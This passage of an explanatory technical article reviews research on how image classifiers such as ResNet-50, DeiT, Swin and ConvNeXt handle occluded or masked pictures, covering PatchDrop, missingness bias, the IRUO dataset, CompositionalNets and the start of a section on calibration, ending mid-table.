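The main comparison was between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many weights. With half of the patches removed at random, DeiT-S scored 70% and ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. DeiT-B, a larger version, scored 81.7% on whole images, 75.5% with half of the patches removed, and 37% with 90% removed, which left only about 20 patches.

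Removing half of the foreground information or half of the background information lowered DeiT-B's accuracy more than removing half of the patches at random. One of these targeted removals left accuracy at 68.1% and the other at 71.3%, but the caption reporting the figures is inconsistent about which is which. Removing background information can hurt accuracy because the least salient patches may cover most of the picture.

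### The explanation from attention

Naseer and colleagues also measured how much the masks changed each network's internal description of a picture. They calculated the correlation between the numbers that feed the final classification step for the whole picture and those for the masked one. A value of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The table gives averages over ImageNet for random removal. ViT-L, TnT-S and T2T-24 are other vision transformers.

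| Network | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| TnT-S | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

ResNet-50's description of an image changed more when a quarter of the patches were removed than DeiT-B's did when three quarters were removed. The exact values are harder to compare across architectures, because a network's descriptions of two unrelated images may also correlate, and more strongly in some networks than in others.

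Their explanation rests on attention. A transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each attention step then calculates a weighted average of values vⱼ taken from the tokens:

z = Σ πⱼvⱼ, with πⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sₖ).

The score sⱼ depends on the content of token j, so the network can learn to give black patches low scores. If half of the tokens are black and all scores are equal, the black tokens receive half of the total weight. Lowering their scores by 3 reduces their share to about 5%. A convolutional filter can't reduce the weight of black patches in this way, because it multiplies the pixels by the same weights whatever their content.

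Attention maps from DeiT-B fit this account. Early layers attended to the whole picture, and later layers concentrated on the remaining patches. Naseer and colleagues doubt that transformers use the position attached to each token to fill in missing patches, because DeiT models kept much of their accuracy when the patches were shuffled, and a transformer without position information still worked reasonably well.

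In another experiment, they shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square. Black then fills 67% of the input without covering any of the picture. Averaged over the four corners, accuracy was 62.9% for DeiT-S and 5.4% for ResNet-50. Shrinking removes some detail for both networks, so missing content can't explain most of this gap. The black area itself must have caused much of ResNet-50's loss of accuracy.

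### Whether the test's grid favours transformers

The squares that PatchDrop removes are the same patches that DeiT uses as tokens. Each token is therefore either intact or completely black, which is the easiest case for separating the two through attention. ResNet-50 does not divide the image into patches, and its filters overlap the borders between black and visible squares.

Naseer and colleagues checked for this advantage by shifting the mask so that its squares no longer lined up with the tokens. Away from the picture's edges, each token then overlaps four mask squares. With half of the squares black, only about one token in 16 stays intact, compared with one in two before. The transformers still did much better than ResNet-50, although ViT-L lost considerable accuracy. But Naseer and colleagues describe the shift as small, so many tokens may still have been almost entirely visible or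 almost entirely black.

Another test varied the size of the squares. Transformers did best when the size was a multiple of the token size, as with 32-pixel squares. But they also beat convolutional networks when the squares were 28 pixels wide, which does not fit the token grid, and when the mask removed individual pixels. Alignment with the grid therefore explains only part of their advantage.

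### Black patches as unfamiliar inputs

ResNet-50's score of 0.1% is what a network would get by giving every picture the same label. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that masks push ResNet-50 towards a small set of labels. When they blacked out random 16-pixel patches, its answers shifted towards "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares somewhat resembles.

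They call this effect missingness bias: the network responds to the mask as if it were part of the scene. To measure it, they used the entropy of the network's answers,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of pictures that receive label k. Entropy is about 10 bits if all 1,000 labels are equally common and zero if every picture gets the same label. ResNet-50's entropy fell steeply as the masked area grew, while that of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, stayed high.

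ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, so losing the object was not the main cause of these changes. Once they had masked a quarter of the picture, most of its new answers had little to do with the original one. By contrast, when ViT-S changed its answer, it usually chose a related class.

The bias changed little whether Jain and colleagues filled the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but blurred patches still reveal some of their content. The bias was also weaker for very large patches.

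A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so hidden patches must be filled with something. A transformer can avoid the fill because attention accepts any number of tokens. An experimenter can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and compute attention over the rest, which keep their positions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked pictures that ResNet-50 mislabels but transformers label correctly after token deletion.

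In their PatchDrop experiments, Naseer and colleagues gave DeiT and ResNet-50 images with the same black squares and deleted no tokens, so token deletion cannot explain their result. Jain and colleagues deleted tokens for ViT-S in most of their experiments, which gave it an advantage, but they also ran a version with black patches. With black patches, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with deleted tokens.

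Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests where the damage in ResNet-50 arises. They set random internal signals to zero at different depths of the network instead of masking the picture.

| Where the signals were set to zero | Accuracy, 25% zeroed | Accuracy, 50% zeroed | Accuracy, 75% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first group of layers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Before the second group | 45.1% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
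| Before the third group | 69.2% | 28.4% | 0.5% |
| Before the fourth group | 74.0% | 64.1% | 19.0% |
| Before the final averaging | 75.7% | 75.2% | 73.6% |

ResNet-50 loses little accuracy when three quarters of its final activations are set to zero, because its last step before classification only averages them over the image. Zeros introduced in early layers pass through dozens of convolutional layers, which combine them with neighbouring values as if they were real signals. Black squares in the input image pass through every layer and also create sharp edges, so they are likely to do harm in a similar way.

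### Training or architecture

DeiT and ResNet-50 also differed in training. DeiT's standard recipe uses strong data augmentation, including CutMix and Random Erasing, so unlike the usual ResNet-50, it was trained on images with missing or replaced regions.

Training affects robustness to patch removal within a single architecture. *TokenMix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained DeiT-S with a variant of CutMix that replaces several separate groups of patches instead of one rectangle, and sets the mixed label according to where a second network locates the important content. This raised accuracy on whole images from 79.8% to 80.8%. With 80% of the patches removed, its lead over CutMix was about 10 points.

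But strong augmentation does not explain the whole gap with ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with only random cropping and horizontal flipping, and ViT-S was still far more robust to black patches. The DeiT-Small network in *MergeMix* kept most of its accuracy with half of the image hidden, even when trained without Mixup or CutMix.

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches removed from each training picture. Masking then changed ResNet-50's predictions much less often, while the results for ViT-S with deleted tokens hardly changed. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to tolerate black patches, but it needs them in its training pictures, whereas ViT-S does not.

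A fairer comparison became possible in 2022 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) compared it with Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the picture. They paired versions of the two networks that had almost the same number of weights, similar training and similar accuracy. For example, the 50-million-weight ConvNeXt scored 83.1% on whole ImageNet pictures, and the Swin of the same size scored 83.2%.

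Ruiz and colleagues repeated the random PatchDrop test on five such pairs. In the 2021 results, ResNet-50 and three other older convolutional networks had lost half their accuracy by the time about 10% of the patches were removed, and were near zero at about 40%. In the newer test, ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even beyond 50%. Up to that point it was only slightly less accurate than Swin, but it fell well behind as the loss became severe.

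This result rules out convolution alone as the cause of ResNet-50's collapse, but it does not separate the effect of ConvNeXt's training from that of its design. The change to the first layer may matter particularly here. ConvNeXt's first layer processes the image in separate 4 × 4 blocks, which fit exactly into PatchDrop's 16-pixel squares, so it never mixes black and visible pixels. ResNet-50's first layer uses overlapping 7 × 7 filters, many of which cross a border between black and visible pixels.

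Swin's lead when many patches are removed is better evidence that attention helps, because training differs little within each pair of models. Ruiz and colleagues also doubted that blank patches simulate occlusion realistically. They generated kitchen scenes in which another object moved in front of the main one, and counted how many initially correct answers stayed correct. Both designs lost accuracy quickly. They performed about equally for most positions of the moving object, but Swin did better when the main object was most hidden.

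### Training networks to ignore foreign patches

Unlike a black square, a real obstacle has shape and texture that can mislead a classifier. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* therefore describes a harder test, which replaces random patches of an image with patches from another photograph. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, and the gap widened as the number of replaced patches grew. The researchers call the ability to ignore such foreign patches "patch selectivity".

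They then trained both networks on similar pictures. Their method, Patch Mixing, divides a training picture into a 7 × 7 grid and fills randomly chosen squares from a second picture. Like CutMix, it mixes the two pictures' labels in proportion to area. Each training batch received Mixup, CutMix or Patch Mixing with equal probability. The researchers switched off Random Erasing because, combined with Patch Mixing, it removed too much of the picture.

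After this training, ConvNeXt matched the original Swin on pictures with foreign patches and lost no accuracy on whole ones. The same training barely changed Swin. ConvNeXt also improved on PatchDrop, which it had not trained on, and beat the original Swin there with a 7 × 7 grid. The researchers conclude that the training gives convolutional networks an ability that transformers already have.

That conclusion holds best for square patches. The researchers also tested the networks on ImageNet pictures with objects such as drones and skateboards pasted onto them. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest versions of the networks.

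| Network | 10% covered | 20% covered | 30% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, original | 63.2% | 41.1% | 38.6% |
| ConvNeXt, Patch Mixing | 64.2% | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Swin, original | 68.0% | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Swin, Patch Mixing | 68.5% | 52.9% | 50.1% |

At 30% occlusion, Patch Mixing improved ConvNeXt by 1.5 points, but the original Swin was still almost 10 points ahead. Much of what ConvNeXt learned from Patch Mixing may therefore be specific to squares on a grid. This would fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most when it resembles the test.

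How the foreign patches are arranged in training also matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared one large rectangle and single patches scattered at random, using the same labels for both. Scattering raised DeiT-S's accuracy on whole pictures from 79.8% to 80.6% but lowered ResNet-50's from 79.3% to 78.3%. When they grouped the patches into several blocks, ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 79.7% and DeiT-S's stayed at 80.6%.

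### Results on newer models

Researchers still use PatchDrop, mostly to compare training methods for transformers. *TdAttenMix* (2025) repeats all three versions of the test on DeiT-S and reports higher accuracy at every level of occlusion after training with a new image-mixing method.

*Growing to See* (2026) covers transformers trained with two current methods, MAE (which learns by reconstructing hidden patches) and DINOv3. It compares ordinary training with schemes that add layers to the network as training proceeds. In one comparison, with half of the image masked, a model trained with one such scheme, Stacking, kept about 75% of its clean accuracy, while one trained the ordinary way kept about 52%. DeiT-S had kept about 88% in 2021. The training and test procedures differ, but being a transformer does not guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy when patches are masked.

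van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested models that learned to match pictures with captions from the web. Such a model can label a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without any training on those classes. The test set had 18 types of vehicle and about 30 pictures of each. The researchers covered parts of each picture in grey, from 0% to 100% of its area in steps of 5%, and summarised each curve as

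average accuracy over all levels / clean accuracy.

A score of 100% would mean that occlusion had no effect. Averaged over five kinds of occlusion, the score rose from 56.0% for a model with 90 million weights to 76.6% for a model in the same family with 1.88 billion.

Extra training on pictures of the vehicles could make accuracy fall faster as more of the picture was covered. Training a new final layer on 16 pictures per class raised one model's accuracy on clean pictures from 55.6% to 84.0%. But when grey dots imitating snow covered 30% of the picture, the model with the new layer scored 43.1%, below the original's 49.1%. Retraining all layers raised clean accuracy to 93.3%, and that model still scored above the original at 30% coverage.

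### Why scattered patches and one block give different curves

Masks that hide the same area can differ in how much border they create and which parts of the object they leave visible. The table compares the amount of border for masks that hide about half of a 224-pixel picture. The last column gives the share of 7 × 7 windows, the size of ResNet-50's first filters, that contain both hidden and visible pixels.

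| Arrangement of the hidden half | Length of border, in pixels | Windows that mix hidden and visible pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One central square, 158 pixels wide | 632 | 8% |
| Random 56-pixel squares | about 720 | 9% |
| Random 32-pixel squares | about 1,370 | 16% |
| Random 16-pixel squares (PatchDrop) | about 2,930 | 34% |
| Random single pixels | about 50,000 | almost 100% |

PatchDrop creates more than four times as much border as a solid square of equal area and disturbs about a third of the first-layer outputs. Nearly all filters outside a solid square still receive normal input. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that missingness bias weakens for very large patches.

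Removing scattered patches is less likely to hide a whole feature than removing one solid block. Suppose a dog's head fills the central 2 × 2 patches of a picture. If PatchDrop removes half of all patches at random, it hides the whole head only about 6% of the time. A solid 158-pixel square hides the head every time, because it covers the central 92 × 92 pixels wherever it is placed within the picture.

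Scattered patches therefore leave more evidence about the object than one solid block does, but they add more artificial borders. They should reduce accuracy less than a solid block if the network can disregard the borders, but may reduce it more if the network responds to them. Naseer and colleagues' results with different grids are consistent with this. When 56-pixel squares hid much of the picture, the gap between transformers and ResNet-50 shrank considerably, probably because squares that large hide the whole object from both.

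van Woerden and colleagues offer the most direct comparison across arrangements. They tested a convolutional network, ResNet-50x4, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, both from the original set of CLIP models and both with a clean accuracy of 34.8% on the vehicles. The table gives average accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Arrangement of the grey area | ResNet-50x4 | ViT-B/16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
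| Dots 1 to 3 pixels wide ("snow") | 38.2% | 60.0% | 21.8 |
| Thin streaks ("rain") | 32.6% | 54.7% | 22.1 |
| Random cells of a 10 × 10 grid | 48.9% | 64.5% | 15.6 |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% | 4.5 |
| One block sliding in from the left | 72.2% | 74.8% | 2.6 |

The transformer's advantage is large when the damage is scattered in many small patches and almost disappears when it is a single block. Each test was a single run on a few hundred pictures, so the two smallest gaps could be due to chance, but a gap of 22 points is too large for that.

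Fine dots also hurt the transformer, because they leave hardly any 16-pixel token intact. Naseer and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where removing half of the image as individual pixels generally lowered accuracy more than removing half of the patches.

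## Objects hidden in real scenes: the IRUO dataset

The occluders in ordinary photographs are leaves, fences and other objects with their own shapes and textures. Researchers usually test with drawn squares instead, because these are easy to make and hide a known area. Kaleb Kassaw, Francesco Luzi and two colleagues built the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) dataset to check whether drawn occluders can substitute for real ones. They described it in 2024 in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, and the journal version appeared in March 2026.

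### Building IRUO from video

The images in IRUO come from OVIS, a collection of videos with labels for how much of each object is hidden. Kassaw and colleagues cropped the objects out of the video frames to make about 88,000 images in 23 classes, such as cat, tiger, parrot and fish. At level 0, nothing hides the object. At level 1, up to half of the object is hidden, and at level 2, more than half of it is.

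About 70% of the videos went into the training set and the rest into the test set, so no object appears in both. The videos contain only about 3,500 objects, with roughly 25 crops of each. Many of the 26,400 test pictures are therefore near-copies of one another, and the test set contains only about a thousand different objects.

Every network was pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers then fine-tuned each one only on unoccluded IRUO images, so the test measures how well recognition of whole objects carries over to partly hidden ones.

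### Accuracy of networks and people

Twenty people labelled pictures from a subset of 552, which had eight pictures per class at each occlusion level. The researchers left out small and blurred pictures to isolate the effect of occlusion. Each person labelled 200 pictures in about an hour, answering a series of questions that narrowed down the class of each object. A cross marked the centre of the picture, where the object usually was. The researchers excluded the results of the two people who did worst relative to others on the same pictures.

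| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

People led Swin-B by 2.5 points at level 1 and 2.8 points at level 2. With 184 pictures per level, each lead amounts to about five pictures. Swin-B's score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the leads are too small to show that people are better. Merging similar classes, such as bird, parrot and poultry, left the gap about the same, so unfamiliar class names probably did not lower people's scores.

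Networks that were more accurate on unoccluded objects were mostly more accurate on occluded ones too. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of their models has an advantage specific to occlusion, and that improving accuracy on unoccluded pictures should also improve it on occluded ones. The full test set supports this more clearly than the subset does. On the full set, each of the 14 models lost between 29 and 35 percentage points of accuracy from level 0 to level 2. As with ImageNet-C, though, the result depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. VGG-16 kept 57% of its unoccluded accuracy and Swin-B with Mixup kept 67%, which looks like progress in handling occlusion specifically.

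ViT-B is the main exception in the table. It had the lowest accuracy on whole objects but lost only 6 points at level 2, where it beat VGG-16 and ResNet-50. But on the full test set, its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 47.7%, a drop similar to those of the other networks. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so they are weak evidence that ViT-B is more robust to occlusion.

Swin-B with Mixup also lost more on the full test set (30 points) than on the subset (17 points). Small size and blur may make hidden objects harder to recognise, or be more common among them. In real scenes the three levels contain different pictures, so some of the loss may come from conditions that accompany occlusion.

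### An earlier test with extreme occlusion

Zhu, Tang and colleagues had earlier found a much larger human lead in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019). They used 500 pictures of five kinds of vehicle and pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, over each vehicle. In 77% of the pictures, these objects hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle. The networks had trained only on unoccluded vehicles.

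| | Nothing hidden | Heavily occluded |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| Two-stage voting model | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| People | not tested | 93.3% |

The voting model designed by Zhu and colleagues detects parts such as wheels and licence plates, then checks whether their positions fit a known vehicle.

The reported human accuracy is generous because participants had no time limit and the researchers excluded 5,359 answers that matched none of the five categories or more than one. The 25 participants could type any name they liked, while the models had the easier task of choosing among five known answers. If all the excluded answers counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73%, still higher than the best model's.

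The experiment also included a network with an added memory designed to restore the signals an unoccluded object would produce. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on pictures with plain masks but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on pictures with pasted objects. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a plain mask mostly suppresses signals inside the network, whereas a real object adds misleading ones. For example, a cat in front of a car activates units that respond to fur.

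### Synthetic boxes compared with real occluders

For a direct comparison, Kassaw and colleagues made a synthetic version of IRUO by covering its unoccluded pictures with black, white, random-noise and zebra-print boxes, and with objects cut from other photographs. They placed each box at random and measured how much of the object it hid, which gave the same three levels of occlusion as in the real pictures. The table shows accuracy on the full test set with more than half of the object hidden.

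| Network | Nothing hidden | Real occluders | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.1% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
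| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4% | 59.7% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 73.1% |

Tests with black boxes underestimate the loss in real scenes, by an amount that depends on the network. Swin-B lost 10 points with black boxes and 30 with real occluders, while ResNet-50 lost 25 and 33, so no single correction factor could convert one set of losses into the other. At level 1, the gap for Swin-B is proportionally larger, with losses of about 1 point for black boxes and 13 for real occluders.

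Black boxes also exaggerate the differences between networks. DeiT-B leads ResNet-50 by 21 points with black boxes but by only 11 with real occluders. PatchDrop also uses black squares, so the large advantage it shows for transformers may overstate their advantage in real scenes.

Similarly, CutMix improved ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 22 points with zebra-print boxes and by 3.5 points with pasted objects, but slightly reduced it with real occluders.

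Zebra is one of IRUO's 23 classes, so the zebra-print result may simply come from networks classifying the box as a zebra. Real scenes can cause the same confusion, because the object in front often belongs to a class the classifier can recognise. If a dog hides most of a cat, "dog" is a reasonable label for the picture but counts as an error. If a parrot hides another parrot, a network can be marked correct for recognising the wrong bird. IRUO's labels do not distinguish these cases.

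The comparison is also imperfectly matched because Level 2 covers all occlusion above 50%, and within that range the real objects may be more hidden on average than the synthetic ones.

### What agreement between rankings can show

Although the losses differ, the order of the models is much the same. Kassaw and colleagues measured this with the Friedman test, which treats each type of occlusion as a judge that ranks the models. For k models and n judges, the test statistic is

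Q = 12n / (k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (r̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²,

where r̄ⱼ is the average rank of model j. If the judges ranked at random, every model's average would be close to the middle rank and Q would be small. With 14 models and six types of occlusion, random rankings give a Q above about 22 only 5% of the time, and perfect agreement gives 78. The measured values were 71.0 for level 1 and 65.5 for level 2, so the rankings agree far more than chance would produce.

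However, five of the six rankings come from synthetic occluders. If those five agreed perfectly and the ranking from real occluders were unrelated to them, Q would still average about 56, well above the threshold. A high Q therefore does not by itself show that synthetic occluders predict the ranking in real scenes.

Based on the published ranks at level 2, the rank correlation with real occluders is 0.95 for black boxes, 0.92 for white boxes, 0.86 for noise, 0.81 for pasted objects and 0.63 for zebra print. Plain boxes predict the ranking well, at least for these models. Agreement is easier, though, because the 14 models are variants of only seven architectures, some of them far apart in accuracy. Ranks also don't measure the size of a loss, so a test with black boxes can help to choose between two networks but can't be used to estimate how often either will fail under real occlusion.

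*Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, a 2026 preprint, is more critical of artificial occluders and concludes that the common ones are unsuitable for evaluating robustness to real occlusion. The researchers trained convolutional networks and transformers on pictures that were clear, covered with geometric shapes, or covered with objects cut from photographs. Networks trained with geometric shapes remained vulnerable to natural occluders and matched the results of 30 human participants less closely than networks trained with natural occluders did.

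The two conclusions apply to different situations, because Kassaw and colleagues ranked networks they had fine-tuned without occluders. Boxes are probably a reasonable basis for ranking networks only when none of the networks has trained on boxes.

*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) isolated the effect of texture by placing irregular shapes over photographs of 196 types of car and filling the same shapes with grey, smoke, foliage or rubble. Foliage and rubble lowered a classifier's accuracy more than grey or smoke did, although they hid the same area. Maps showed that the regions influencing the network were on the visible parts of the car when the fill was grey, but often on the occluder when it was foliage or rubble.

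They then used this finding to design a method that compares each picture with clean reference images, marks the regions that look out of place and paints them grey. The method also estimates how much of the picture is covered and passes the picture to a network trained for that level of occlusion. Average accuracy over all levels of occlusion was 18.5 points higher than with ordinary training on occluded pictures.

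### The dispute over CompositionalNets

CompositionalNets are networks designed specifically for partly hidden objects. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the last layers of a convolutional network with a model of object parts. For each class, this model learns which parts to expect at which positions, with separate versions for different viewpoints. It also has a general model of what occluders look like. In simplified form, the score of class y is

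score(y) = maxₘ Σᵢ max[log p(fᵢ | y, m), log p(fᵢ | occluder)],

where fᵢ describes the picture at position i and m is the viewpoint. At each position, the better of the two explanations counts.

Suppose a visible wheel contributes −2 to the score for "car", and a bush covering the wheel would contribute −20 because it looks nothing like a wheel. If the occluder model assigns the bush −6, that value replaces the −20. Covering the wheel then lowers the score by 4 points instead of 18, and the visible parts can still determine the label. Human vision may work similarly. People recognise objects much better behind a visible occluder than when the same parts are deleted, as *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* notes, perhaps because the occluder accounts for the missing parts.

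Kortylewski and colleagues tested the design on vehicles with synthetic occluders and on vehicles hidden by other objects in ordinary photographs. The table shows results for the ordinary photographs. Both networks use the ResNeXt architecture. "Pasted occluders" means that the training images included artificially covered vehicles.

| Network and training | 0% hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
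|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, unoccluded pictures | 99.5% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% |
| CompositionalNet, unoccluded pictures | 99.0% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| ResNeXt, pasted occluders added | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| CompositionalNet, pasted occluders added | 99.0% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 91.8% |

When both networks were trained on unoccluded pictures, the CompositionalNet led the ordinary network by 18 points at the heaviest occlusion level, or 13 pictures out of only 73. Adding pasted occluders to the training pictures cut the lead to two pictures, so they helped the ordinary network with real occluders here, whereas CutMix did not on IRUO.

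In the same experiments, two networks ranked differently with synthetic occluders than with real ones. TDAPNet, another network designed for occlusion, averaged 92.8% on the synthetic vehicle test, while ResNeXt averaged 83.4%. On real photographs, after the same training, TDAPNet averaged 86.4% and ResNeXt 87.7%.

On IRUO, CompositionalNet came last of the 14 models at every occlusion level of the full test set. Kassaw and colleagues suggest the reason is that IRUO's scenes and classes are much more varied than the vehicle pictures on which the design had succeeded. The accuracies support this kind of explanation, because CompositionalNet was already 9 points behind VGG-16 with nothing hidden and lost about as much accuracy as VGG-16 when more than half of the object was hidden. Its main weakness on IRUO was therefore in recognising objects even when they were fully visible. Many of these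 objects are animals, which change shape as they move, and Kortylewski and colleagues say their own model could represent animals better.

Their own test on ImageNet classes supports this. With 25 classes and 60–80% of the object hidden, a CompositionalNet scored 31.3%, compared with 20.7% for a ResNeXt trained with Cutout. With 100 classes, its lead shrank to 14.7% against 10.5%, and it fell 4 points behind on unoccluded pictures. The version of the design also matters, since Kassaw and colleagues cite an earlier conference version, while the 2020 article got its best results with ResNeXt.

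*Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (King, Leeds and colleagues, 2025) reports an even worse result on ten grocery items photographed in cupboards, on counters and in refrigerators. After training on items photographed alone, a CompositionalNet that also models the background found and correctly named only about 9% of the items, compared with 51% for YOLO, a standard object detector. King and colleagues attribute the low score to crowded scenes, because the design had worked on pictures of single objects. Adding the crowded pictures to YOLO's training raised its score to 79%.

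### Fences, leaves and other diffuse occluders

A fence or a branch hides many small parts of an object. Kassaw and colleagues call such occluders diffuse, and define diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that do not belong to the occluder. If only the four pixels that share a side count as neighbours, a checkerboard with squares s pixels wide has a diffuseness of 1/s, which is 1 for single-pixel squares and about 0.06 for squares 16 pixels wide.

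People and Swin were about equally accurate when grey boxes hid much of the object, but people were clearly ahead when straight grids or slanted lines covered the picture. At the highest level of occlusion, with 70% to 90% hidden, the difference between boxes and grids was about 9 points, larger than the human lead with real occluders. In a second test, which used regular patterns of small squares, Swin fell further behind people when the squares were at most 4 pixels wide than when they were 8 or 16.

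The researchers' explanation, as for the fine dots in the military-vehicle tests, is that small occluders leave few of a transformer's patches clean. ViT's attention maps fit this explanation, since attention to the visible parts of the object weakened as the squares shrank.

These grids are drawings, so the results apply to real fences and leaves only by analogy. The researchers justify using drawings because the rankings agree, but the gap between a network and people could still differ in size. Each test also used only about 250 pictures and five people.

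The weakness can be severe even in newer models. In the vehicle tests by van Woerden and colleagues, a model with 320 million weights lost 22 points of accuracy when wide vertical bars covered about 80% of the picture, and 60 points when thin streaks of artificial rain covered the same share. Kassaw's doctoral dissertation, *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (2025), describes a partial remedy in which extra learned components at the input of a vision transformer filter out diffuse occluders. This raised accuracy on such pictures with little added computation.

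### Newer tests of occlusion

The newest network in the IRUO comparison, Swin, dates from 2021, so the results may not apply to current models. Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) compared people with newer networks on photographs with controlled amounts of occlusion. Models trained on both pictures and text beat people on heavily occluded photographs, while most models trained on pictures alone lost accuracy steeply. People had to answer quickly, which probably put them at a disadvantage compared with Zhu and colleagues' participants, who were not rushed.

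*D-Feat Occlusions* (Mallick, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced another dataset of naturally hidden objects for classification in real scenes. It used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in the region behind the occluder or to supply extra features to the classifier. This made both convolutional networks and transformers more robust to real and simulated occluders.

Other recent benchmarks test how well models recognize occlusion itself. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tests 22 models that answer questions about pictures, using 1,365 composite images and questions such as whether a bottle is partly hidden. Many did no better than guessing on that question, and people did far better. *RealOOB* (2026) uses mostly real photographs, with the boundaries where one surface hides another marked pixel by pixel. It measures how accurately a model finds those boundaries, but not whether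 the model can name the object behind them.

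## Whether confidence falls as accuracy falls

An accuracy curve shows how often a classifier is wrong, but not whether its confidence was low when it was wrong. A classifier that mislabels 60% of noisy pictures can still be useful if its confidence is low on the ones it mislabels, because the system using it can then withhold the answer or refer the picture to a person. If its confidence is high on every picture, nobody knows which answers to check. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical images, where a doctor reviews the cases on which the model has low confidence. The doctor would not review mistakes the model made with high confidence.

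The last step of a classifier, called softmax, turns its scores for the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Suppose a mistake costs c and a review by a person costs a. If p is the true probability that the label is right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, so the classifier should answer only when

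p > 1 − a/c.

Selective classification means withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a review, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 90%. This rule works only if the classifier's confidence is close to that probability. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that most earlier methods assumed that pictures in use come from the training distribution, an assumption that noise and occlusion can make false.

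### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of its answers with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a classifier's n answers into bins of similar confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

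where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. The following example uses invented figures for 100 clean and 100 noisy pictures, each set split into two bins.

| | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, less confident half | 50 | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Clean, more confident half | 50 | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Noisy, less confident half | 50 | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
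| Noisy, more confident half | 50 | 80% | 54% | 26 points |

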